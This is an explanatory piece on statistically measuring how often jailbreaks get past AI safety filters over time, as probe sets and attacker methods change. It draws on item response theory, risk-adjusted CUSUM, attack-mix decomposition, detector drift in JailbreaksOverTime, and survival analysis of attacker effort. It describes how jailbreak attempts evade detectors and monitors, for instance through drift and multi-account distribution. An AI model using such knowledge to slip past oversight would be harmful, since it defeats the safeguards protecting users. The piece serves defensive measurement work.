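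| January | 2.0% | not yet in use | 100 |
| June (overlap) | 1.6% | 4.0% | 80 |
| December | retired | 3.0% | 60 |

The rate on set A fell by a fifth and the rate on set B by a quarter, so the index is 100 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 60. Someone comparing the raw figures would see a rise from 2% to 3%.

Every link adds error. If each link uses four weeks of overlap, with about 40 bypasses on one probe set and 80 on the other, the errors from four links could leave the index at half or double its correct value.

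Chaining can also mislead without any noise. Suppose a developer trains its filters on each year's probes, which halves the bypass rate on that set from 4% to 2%. At the end of each year the team introduces a fresh set, on which the rate is again 4%. Chaining includes each halving in the index but removes each jump back to 4% as a difference between probe sets. After four years the index has fallen from 100 to about 6, although fresh attacks succeed as often as they did at the start. A team that chains its results should therefore also publish the first result on each fresh set. These first results are comparable only to the extent that the team builds each set with the same method and effort.

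### Separating the probe from the system

School examiners face a similar task when pupils sit different papers in different years. They use item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each pupil together. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied it to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. Written for bypasses, their formula is

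$$P(\text{bypass})=\frac{1}{1+e^{a(\theta-b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the system's resistance, $b$ the probe's difficulty (how hard it is to resist) and $a$ its discrimination, which determines how sharply the probe separates strong systems from weak ones. When $\theta$ equals $b$, the probe succeeds half the time.

Suppose every old probe in the overlap run has $b=0$ and every probe, old or new, has $a=1$. The old set's bypass rate of 2% then means that the system's resistance, $\theta$, is 3.89. The new probes succeed 4% of the time on the same system, so their difficulty is 0.71. When the new set later produces 17 bypasses, or 3.4%, $\theta$ is 4.06. The old set would then have had a bypass rate of 1.7%, or 8 to 9 bypasses. If the difference is more than chance, the filters have become slightly stronger.

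Dividing 3.4% by the link factor of 2 also gives 1.7%, so at low rates the simple ratio works nearly as well when all probes discriminate equally. Probes usually differ in discrimination, however. If the new probes had a discrimination of 2, the same 17 bypasses would correspond to about 9 on the old set. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each of eight benchmarks, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all of them.

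The method is most useful when systems have answered different probes, because it places them all on one scale. It can also separate systems that all score well. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied the same formula to a set of harmful dialogues. In that set, 67 of 77 models gave safe responses to more than 95% of the prompts, but their estimated resistance still ranged from 1.19 to 6.06.

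The drawback is that this method needs probe results from many systems. A team that monitors one product has only a few versions of it, too few to estimate two numbers for every probe. Even with nearly 200 models, the estimates can be unstable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the formula to half of their models, picked the 25 AdvBench benchmark prompts with the highest discrimination, and estimated the discrimination of those prompts again from the other half. Only 28% of the apparent discrimination remained, which is another case of selection error. Adding prior assumptions that pull extreme values towards typical ones raised this to 68%.

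### When a patch changes the difficulties

Item response models assume that the relative difficulty of the probes is the same for every system. Developers violate this assumption whenever they patch one weakness.

Suppose all the common probes come from one attack family. The developer trains a classifier on that family, and the bypass rate on the common probes falls from 2% to 0.5%. New probes from other families have a 4% bypass rate both before and after the patch, but the team only tests them after it. Based on the common probes, the formula gives a resistance of 5.29 after the patch, up from 3.89. For the new probes to have a 4% bypass rate at that higher resistance, their difficulty must be about 2.1, which implies a bypass rate of 14% before the patch. The analysis therefore shows the patch reducing the new probes' bypass rate by more than two-thirds, when it actually had no effect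 on them.

The Gemma study suggests that such uneven changes are common. Between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the attack success rate fell from 83.3% to 1.9% for cybercrime, but only from 79.6% to 52.8% for misinformation. The attacks differed between the two models, so these rates don't measure the difficulty of fixed probes, but they make it hard to believe that a single resistance score could describe both models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also rejected a single safety score for their eight benchmarks. They needed three separate dimensions, and some benchmarks rewarded refusals that another penalised.

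A team can check for uneven changes with a person-fit statistic, which measures how improbable a system's pattern of results is, given its overall resistance. Examiners use it to find pupils who fail easy questions but pass hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried it on models instructed to be extremely cautious only in the category of harm where each was weakest, which closely resembles a targeted patch. The statistic flagged 90% of these runs, at a threshold that also flags 10% of ordinary models. Overall resistance changed very little in the same runs, so a team that looked only at $\theta$ would probably have missed the intervention. The test used 196 prompts from a benchmark of plain harmful requests, and a set with very few bypasses would provide less information for the statistic.

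It is safest to draw the common probes from many attack families. The team can then estimate the link separately from each family and leave out any family whose bypass rate changes very differently from the rest. It should report that family's change on its own, because the change may come from a successful patch, which is a real improvement.

### A separate baseline for every probe

Surgeons face a similar problem when their mix of patients changes. A hospital that monitors deaths with an ordinary CUSUM, the running sum that restarts at zero, may get an alarm because it has admitted sicker patients. *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine* credits Steiner and colleagues with the remedy, a risk-adjusted CUSUM published in 2000. Before each operation, a formula predicts the patient's risk from facts such as age and blood pressure. A death then counts for more if the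 patient's predicted risk was low. *Risk-adjusted monitoring of surgical performance* illustrates such methods with 6,994 heart operations at a British centre between 1992 and 1998.

For probes, each one's expected success rate $p_t$ takes the place of the common 2%. The team chooses an odds ratio $R$ that it wants to detect, and adds this score to the sum after each probe:

$$W_t=y_t\log R-\log(1-p_t+R\,p_t)$$

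Here $y_t$ is 1 for a bypass and 0 otherwise. With $R=2$, a probe with an expected bypass rate of 2% adds 0.67 if it bypasses the filter and subtracts 0.02 if it fails. A probe with an expected rate of 9% adds 0.61 or subtracts 0.09.

This solves the problem of the refreshed set with 400 old probes at 2% and 100 new ones at 9%. If 17 probes succeed, a CUSUM that uses this score with an expected rate of 2% for every probe gains 1.9 and moves towards an alarm. The risk-adjusted sum changes by

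$$17\times 0.693-400\times\log 1.02-100\times\log 1.09\approx -4.8$$

and so stays at zero or returns towards it, because 17 is exactly the expected number. If the odds of every probe had really doubled, the set would produce about 32 bypasses and the sum would gain 5.8. The team can therefore replace probes at any time without restarting the monitor.

In simulations, Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, found the risk-adjusted CUSUM much better at detecting changes than a popular chart that plots results against expectations case by case. But Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* that charts of observed minus expected events are easier to read. Steiner and Woodall suggest that anyone who prefers the simpler chart should run the CUSUM in the background to raise the alarms. A team could do the same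 and show its managers only that it expected 17 bypasses and saw 17.

To estimate the expected rates, the team can send the 100 new probes to the baseline system five times, which gives 500 results and about 45 bypasses. That is enough for a rough group average, but five tries are too few to estimate each probe's rate well, so the team should estimate rates for families or types of request. It must also leave out the run it used to select the probes, because that run would put the expected rate at 100%. If the team sets the expected rates too low, the comparison will again show a false rise.

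A developer can train its filters on a probe and make the expected rate obsolete, whereas a surgeon can't change a patient's age. The risk-adjusted sum will then stay near zero while the probe set becomes less relevant. This method corrects for a harder or easier set, but it doesn't make an outdated one relevant again.

### Test sets designed for replacement

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, automate the renewal of a probe set. Their method uses existing attack programs to turn 200 harmful requests from a public benchmark into a large pool of candidate prompts. It tests these on four small open models, the development models, and ranks each prompt by how many of the four it gets past. The top 500 become the test set. To renew it, the team reruns the process with different random choices, newer attack programs or newer development models.

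The chosen prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on ten other models that had played no part in the selection, compared with 53.1% for a random 500 from the same pool. Choosing prompts on one group of models and measuring on another avoids the selection error described above, because lucky successes on the development models don't count towards the scores of the models being measured.

Strong prompts are not always the best for comparing models, because differences between models shrink when nearly every prompt succeeds. A test set of the top-ranked prompts separated 71.1% of model pairs with confidence, compared with 86.7% for the random set. A set built by choosing the best prompts for each harmful request in turn separated 84.4% and still had a success rate of 73.3%. It also covered all 200 requests, while the simple ranking left out more than a fifth of them.

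Zhang and colleagues tested how much the results depend on the edition of the probe set. They built a second edition that shared no prompts with the first and ranked ten models with each. The rank correlation was 0.82, meaning the two editions ordered 4 of the 45 pairs of models differently. That is reassuring for ranking very different models, but it doesn't establish that the bypass rates themselves agree, as a weekly series requires.

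In a smaller test, the probe set was rebuilt without the Llama models in the development group. The measured rate of one hardened Llama model fell by a fifth, from 7.0% to 5.6%, although the model had not changed. The rate for another moved only from 93.8% to 93.6%. A team watching for a rise from 2% to 4% would still need an overlap run between editions. Producing the new set automatically is cheap, and the money saved could fund the extra weeks of overlap.

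### Revised tests in the system cards of 2026

The system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, the report OpenAI published with the model in May 2026, gives results only for the newer, harder test of prohibited content, so a reader can't use it to continue the series from the older test. OpenAI also ran three earlier models on the newer test, so the models can be compared, and it used a paired McNemar test to check which changes were significant. The share of acceptable answers fell from 86.7% to 70.3% for gore and from 85.7% to 80.6% for sexual content, and OpenAI found no significant change in the other six categories. These tests cover the model without the additional filters around it.

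OpenAI built the newer test around cases that its existing models handled badly. Later models tend to look better than they are on such a test, because it concentrates on their predecessors' weaknesses and may miss new ones. This choice of cases therefore can't easily explain the two declines.

The earlier models in this comparison may also have changed. OpenAI used their latest versions and warns that the scores may differ from those published at launch. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card has a similar warning. If an older model's score differs between two cards, the cause may be a change in the model, a change in the test, or chance, so the older model can't serve as a fixed reference.

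Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 introduces a multi-turn test of election integrity and uses it to compare the new model with Claude Opus 4.8. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its test on tracking and surveillance to keep up with new threats. The nearest thing to an overlap run is in the card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports standard tests of harmful requests and harder, experimental ones in separate sections. Since both sets were run on the same model, later readers have at least one point at which to join the two series.

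## What can be inferred when attackers change their methods?

A team that revises its probe set knows the revision date and can arrange an overlap run, but attackers change their methods without notice, often because a filter has just stopped them. Tests for dating a change need a stable period before it. Real attack traffic may never have one, because people copy techniques that work, drop those that fail and look for new ones after every patch.

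In the earlier example, one attack family succeeds 11% of the time and all others succeed 1% of the time. If the stronger family starts with 10% of the attempts and its use grows 10% a week faster than that of the others, after about 14 weeks it accounts for 30% of the attempts, and the total bypass rate has doubled from 2% to 4%. A CUSUM that raises an alarm during this climb correctly detects a rise in the bypass rate, even though every filter works exactly as it did before.

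If a patch completely blocks the stronger family of attacks, the bypass rate drops to 0.9% until attackers find a replacement. A team that takes its baseline from those weeks will mistake the return to 2% for a failure of the filters.

### Splitting a rise into mix and filters

The total bypass rate is the sum of each family's share of the attempts, $w_f$, times its own bypass rate, $r_f$:

$$R=\sum_f w_f\,r_f$$

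If attack family A has a bypass rate of 1% and family B has a rate of 11%, moving from a 90/10 mix to 70/30 raises the total rate from 2% to 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 11% = 4%, even though neither family's rate has changed.

Usually the shares and the rates change together. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to separate them in 1955, for comparing populations with different age structures. With subscript 0 for the earlier period and 1 for the later one, her decomposition is

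$$R_1-R_0=\sum_f (w_{f1}-w_{f0})\,\frac{r_{f0}+r_{f1}}{2}+\sum_f (r_{f1}-r_{f0})\,\frac{w_{f0}+w_{f1}}{2}$$

The first sum is the part due to the mix and the second is the part due to changes within families. Take this case, in which the total again rises from 2% to 4%:

| | Share before | Share after | Bypass rate before | Bypass rate after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Family A | 90% | 80% | 1% | 1% |
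| Family B | 10% | 20% | 11% | 16% |

The change in mix accounts for 1.25 of the 2 percentage points, and the higher rate within family B accounts for 0.75. The new mix at the old rates would have added 1 point, and the new rates at the old mix would have added 0.5. The remaining 0.5 arises only because both changed, and Kitagawa's formula divides it equally by convention.

*Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components* (Vaupel and Canudas Romo) proves a related formula for averages that change continuously. For attack families, the part of the change in the total bypass rate that is due to the mix equals the covariance between the families' bypass rates and the growth rates of their shares. When attackers copy what works, the families with high bypass rates grow fastest, so the covariance is positive and pushes the total rate up even if the filters never change.

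A team can also split the attempts by other factors, such as language or type of harm. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* gives methods for any number of factors and warns against confusing decomposition with regression. A person's race may help predict whether they are poor, yet changes in racial make-up may explain little of the change in the poverty rate. Likewise, an attack family can be by far the most successful and still contribute nothing to a rise in the overall bypass rate, if neither its share of attempts nor its own bypass rate has changed.

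The result depends on how the team draws the boundaries between families. If it had put A and B under one label, the shift from 90/10 to 70/30 would look like a change within one family, and the team would attribute its effect to the filters. Attackers can also improve a template without leaving its family, so the second sum may reflect better templates as well as weaker filters. Estimates for small families are also noisy. At a 10% share, family B has only 50 of 500 attempts, but reliably detecting a rise in its bypass rate from 11% to 16% takes about 730 attempts from that family in each period.

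The method fails when a new family appears, because that family has no earlier bypass rate to put into the formula. Suppose a new family C makes up 10% of attempts and succeeds 22% of the time. A and B keep their old bypass rates, with shares of 81% and 9%, so the overall bypass rate is 4%. The counts from the two periods give no information about how much of C the old filters would have let through. If they would have let through 22%, the change in mix explains the entire rise. If they would have stopped all of it, the formula assigns 0.9 points to the mix and 1.1 to the filters.

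As with a revised probe set, a developer can measure how often C bypasses the old version of its system. Outside testers can still report that A and B now contribute 1.8 points to the total and C contributes 2.2, without claiming to know how the old filters would have handled C.

### Ten months of attacks on a frozen detector

The best public record of this kind of drift is *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025). It collects about 3,900 jailbreak attempts and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023, and studies how well a detector that screens prompts keeps working over that period.

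Most of the attempts are simulated using templates from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreak templates and voted on them. The researchers collected 188 archived copies of the site, which contained 76 usable templates, and drew ten attempts for each day, producing about 3,000 in total. Half the draws favoured templates with many votes, to imitate novices, and half favoured templates that were gaining votes quickly, to imitate experienced users. Roughly 900 more attempts came from JailbreakHub, a collection from online forums and prompt-sharing sites. The researchers relabelled this collection because many original labels were unsuitable. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a public set of chatbot conversations.

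A small language model was trained to detect jailbreak attempts on the first month of data and then left unchanged. The share of attempts it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Since the detector stayed the same, changes in the attempts must have caused the increase.

Retraining the detector every week removed nearly all of this loss. At a setting that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts, the frozen detector caught 95.8% of attempts over the whole period and the retrained one caught 99.7%. The retrained detector performed as well when trained on its own labels as on human labels. Piet and colleagues attribute this to slow drift, which lets the detector label most new attempts correctly before they have changed much.

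Self-training needs enough human labels at the start and frequent retraining. With only one week of labels and retraining every two months, the detector did no better than one that was never retrained. Self-training also did poorly when attacks changed suddenly. In tests with two automated attack methods that were absent from the data, the self-trained detector caught only 9% of the prompts from one and 12% from the other. A second system, which checks whether a suspicious template also gets the model to answer other harmful requests, caught 40% and 59%.

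These figures are not bypass rates, because the model may still refuse an attempt that the detector misses. The simulation is also an imperfect model of real attackers, because website votes are only a rough guide to how often a template is used, and the researchers assumed that each template first appeared on the day its vote total peaked. With 3,000 draws from 76 templates, the average template appears about 40 times, so failing to recognise one popular template can noticeably raise the missed share. In a four-week window with perhaps 360 attempts, 5.5% is only about 20 prompts.

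The study by Piet and colleagues assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it, and it excludes multi-turn attacks. Drift could be much faster when attackers are actively trying to evade the detector. The researchers would have preferred to test on providers' own traffic, but privacy restrictions prevented this.

There seems to be no public successor with data from 2024 or later. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) lists 32 published attacks from November 2022 to November 2024, with 15 in roughly the first year and 17 in the second. Researchers were therefore still publishing new families at the end of that period. But the list is a selection of research papers, so it doesn't show how often anyone used these attacks.

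### What the logs leave out

A provider has real traffic, but attackers and the provider's own responses both shape what its logs contain. A new family of attacks can go almost undetected. If a log detector recognises the new family as poorly as the self-trained detector recognised the two automated methods, it will flag only about ten of every 100 attempts and miss many of the successful ones.

Banning malicious users can reduce harm while raising the bypass rate, because it changes who remains. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, mentions detecting and banning such users among the safeguards companies may use. Suppose 450 of 500 weekly attempts are crude and succeed 1% of the time, while 50 are skilled and succeed 11% of the time. The expected total is 10 bypasses, a rate of 2%. If the provider then bans the people behind 400 of the crude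 attempts, the expected number of bypasses falls to 6, but the rate triples to 6% because only 100 attempts are left.

Repeated attempts by the same person also distort the bypass rate. Suppose 20 people make 500 attempts in a week. Ten succeed on their first attempt and stop, and the other ten fail 49 times each. The bypass rate is 2% per attempt but 50% per person. If the ten unsuccessful people give up after 24 attempts the next week, there are only 250 attempts, and the rate per attempt doubles to 4% because those people stopped sooner. The team should therefore report both rates and state how it determines which attempts came from the same person.

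That grouping is difficult when one person has many accounts. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses this problem for attackers who copy a model's abilities with many queries. Anthropic has reported that such attackers use several accounts in different locations, which makes related queries hard to link. The paper concludes that existing defences of this kind probably detect attacks only in hindsight.

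*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tests a monitor that groups similar conversations from different accounts and examines each suspicious group as a whole. With 100 times as much harmless background traffic, it caught 85.0% of the misuse, compared with 68.3% for a monitor that scored each conversation separately. It wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless conversations. If harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 100 to 1, about five in six flagged conversations would be harmless, so the number of flags can't be used as a count of attacks.

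A better detector can raise the recorded number of bypasses, but it can also lower the bypass rate. If it detects 250 failed attempts that the old one missed, 10 bypasses in 500 attempts become 10 in 750, and the rate falls from 2% to 1.3%. The provider can prevent this break in the series by running both detectors on the same stored traffic, for as long as its privacy rules allow it to keep the conversations.

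### Testing prompts as a batch

A provider can compare a whole batch of prompts with an earlier one instead of judging prompts one at a time. A two-sample test checks whether two collections could have come from the same source. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, applies this idea to a model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes as it reads a prompt. The test needs only a reference batch without attacks, so the provider doesn't have to know in advance what a new attack looks like. It scores the new batch and identifies the internal features that differ most from the reference.

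The main difficulty is that harmless prompts dilute the attacks. Suppose a feature appears in 80% of attack prompts and 5% of harmless ones, and attacks make up 1% of the batch. The share of prompts with the feature then rises only from 5% to 5.75%. Even if the 5% baseline is known exactly, a simple test with a 2.5% risk of a false alarm needs about 6,900 prompts to detect this rise 80% of the time. If attacks make up 0.1% of the batch, the test needs nearly 100 times as many.

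A more distinctive feature greatly reduces the number of prompts needed to detect attacks. If it appears in only 0.1% of harmless prompts, fewer than 500 prompts are enough when 1% are attacks. Newer methods therefore search for small regions where a batch differs from the reference. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (2025) describes one such method, whose uses include detecting computer network intrusions. Searching many regions raises the risk of a false alarm, which the provider can measure by running the same search on batches it believes contain no attacks.

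The workshop paper reports that its test detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests on a collection of jailbreaks for Llama 3. The published abstract gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so it's hard to judge how the test would perform on a provider's traffic. A clean reference batch is also hard to find, because old traffic contains attacks that nobody noticed. If the reference batch has as many attacks from a family as the new batch, the test can't detect that family.

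A positive result establishes only that the overall mix of prompts has changed. Students returning from holiday could cause that, as could a popular new app built on the model. *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (2021) instead tests whether the new sample is substantially worse than the reference, rather than whether it differs at all. It counts a sample as worse if it contains more outliers, but an unusual prompt need not be an attack. *Failing Loudly* (2018), an earlier study of such tests, treats detecting a shift and characterising it as separate goals. To characterise a shift, people have to read the prompts that contributed most to the alarm. If those prompts belong to a new attack family, the team can send them to the system to find out how many get through.

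### Three ways to measure the protection

A team can hold different things constant when attackers keep changing:

| Measure | What the team holds constant | What can change the result besides the filters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bypass rate on a frozen probe set | The attacks | Training on those probes |
| Bypass rate of current attacks | The budget for finding them, such as 40 hours and 2,000 queries | New attack methods and more skilled testers |
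| Effort to the first success | The definition of success | New attack methods, published attacks and more skilled testers |

A frozen set of attacks is best for detecting weaker filters, but it can't reveal new attacks. The test setup also needs to stay fixed, including any role or tone the model is told to adopt. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) held attacks fixed and varied the role or tone. Across seven models and three attacks, this alone could raise or lower the bypass rate substantially. A customer's app may give the model a role that the weekly probes never include.

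The second measure is closer to what users can obtain today. The team gives its testers the same budget each time, lets them look for whatever works, and measures the resulting attacks on fresh requests. A rise could mean weaker filters or better attacks, so the developer should also run each generation of attacks on both versions of the system. These results are invented:

| | Last year's system | This year's system |
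| --- | --- | --- |
| Last year's attacks | 2% | 1% |
| This year's attacks | 6% | 4% |

When each year's attacks are tested on the same year's system, the bypass rate doubles from 2% to 4%. The new system is better against both sets of attacks, but the rate rose because attackers improved more than the filters did. The 6% rate for this year's attacks on last year's system may be too low, because testers developed those attacks against this year's system. Mitra's attacks on Gemma mostly failed on any generation other than the one they targeted.

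### Attempts that never succeed

The third measure, effort to the first success, is unknown for attempts that end without succeeding. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They use survival analysis, which counts an unfinished case as evidence up to the time observation stops.

Suppose ten testers each have 20 hours to get past the filters. Four succeed, after 2, 5, 9 and 14 hours. One leaves after 6 hours for other work, and five are still trying at the end. The average time for the four who succeeded is 7.5 hours, but this leaves out the six who did not. If stronger filters had stopped all but the fastest tester, the average would have dropped to 2 hours, making the system look easier to break when it had become harder.

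The Kaplan–Meier estimator uses all ten testers. At each time $t_i$ when someone succeeds, it divides the number of successes $d_i$ by the number still trying, $n_i$, and multiplies the remaining shares together:

$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

| Hour | Testers still trying | Successes | Estimated share without success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
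| 5 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 9 | 7 | 1 | 69% |
| 14 | 6 | 1 | 57% |

The tester who left at hour 6 counts at hours 2 and 5 but not after that. An estimated 43% or so of testers would succeed within 20 hours, so the median time is longer than 20 hours. The method assumes that people who stop early had the same prospects as those who continued. That is reasonable for a tester who moved to another project, but not for an attacker who gave up because nothing was working or one the provider banned for coming close to succeeding.

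The hazard is the chance that an attacker who hasn't yet succeeded will succeed in the next interval. With a constant hazard of 2% per try, half of all attackers succeed within 35 tries. If the hazard doubles to 4%, half succeed within 17.

In *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, Topol (2026) applied these methods to three small open models, sending each one 60 harmful prompts and repeating each prompt unchanged until it succeeded or had failed ten times. For Phi-3 Mini, 57% of the prompts had not succeeded after five tries and 48% had not after ten, compared with 90% after ten for Llama 3.2 and 93% for Qwen 3. A log-rank test, which compares the successes at each try with the number expected if two models had the same hazard, showed a clear difference between Phi-3 Mini and the other two (p < 0.0001) but no significant difference between Llama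 3.2 and Qwen 3 (p = 0.48).

Phi-3 Mini's average hazard fell from about 11% per try over the first five tries to about 3% over the next five. If every try starts a new conversation, earlier tries can't affect the model's responses. The fall is then more likely to have occurred because the easiest prompts succeeded first, leaving the harder ones, than because the model became more resistant. Hazard could fall in logged traffic for the same reason if the luckiest or most skilled attackers leave first.

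Repetition also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If its errors are independent, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers will flag at least one of ten harmless answers for 9.6% of prompts, close to the 10% that Topol reports for Llama 3.2. The judge in this study disagreed with human labels in 17.1% of the cases used to check it, so the small differences between the two stronger models deserve little weight.

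### Ten minutes and seven hours

The best-known measurement of attacker effort comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. It timed how long expert testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works for many harmful requests, in this case requests about biological misuse. The testers needed 10 minutes for a system released in 2024 and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, for one released six months later, in 2025.

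Both attacks worked about equally well once the testers had them. A bypass rate measured with the finished attacks would therefore have shown almost no difference between the two systems, even though the second was much harder to break.

The factor of 40 doesn't cleanly measure how much the filters improved, however. The testers had probably become more skilled between the two tests, which would shorten the second search and make the improvement look smaller than it is. But the first attack was already public, so the 10 minutes don't include the work of inventing it, while the 7 hours include developing a new one. This difference could make the improvement look larger than it is. If the second attack became public, the next tester might also need only minutes to get past the same filters.

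Two times are also very little data. If each comes from a single search with a constant chance of success per minute, a measured ratio of 40 is compatible with any true ratio from about 1 to 1,600. The range would be much narrower if several testers worked separately on each system and the analysis included unfinished searches. As a control, the same testers could have attacked the first system again six months later without using the public attack. The change in their times would have shown how much their own skill mattered.

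The UK government's press release for the findings, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the increase as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. But the institute doesn't name the two systems, so readers can't tell whether they come from the same developer. The institute also found that progress was uneven. Some recent systems were still vulnerable to basic, widely available attacks, and systems with strong protection against biological misuse were often much easier to break on other subjects. The institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.
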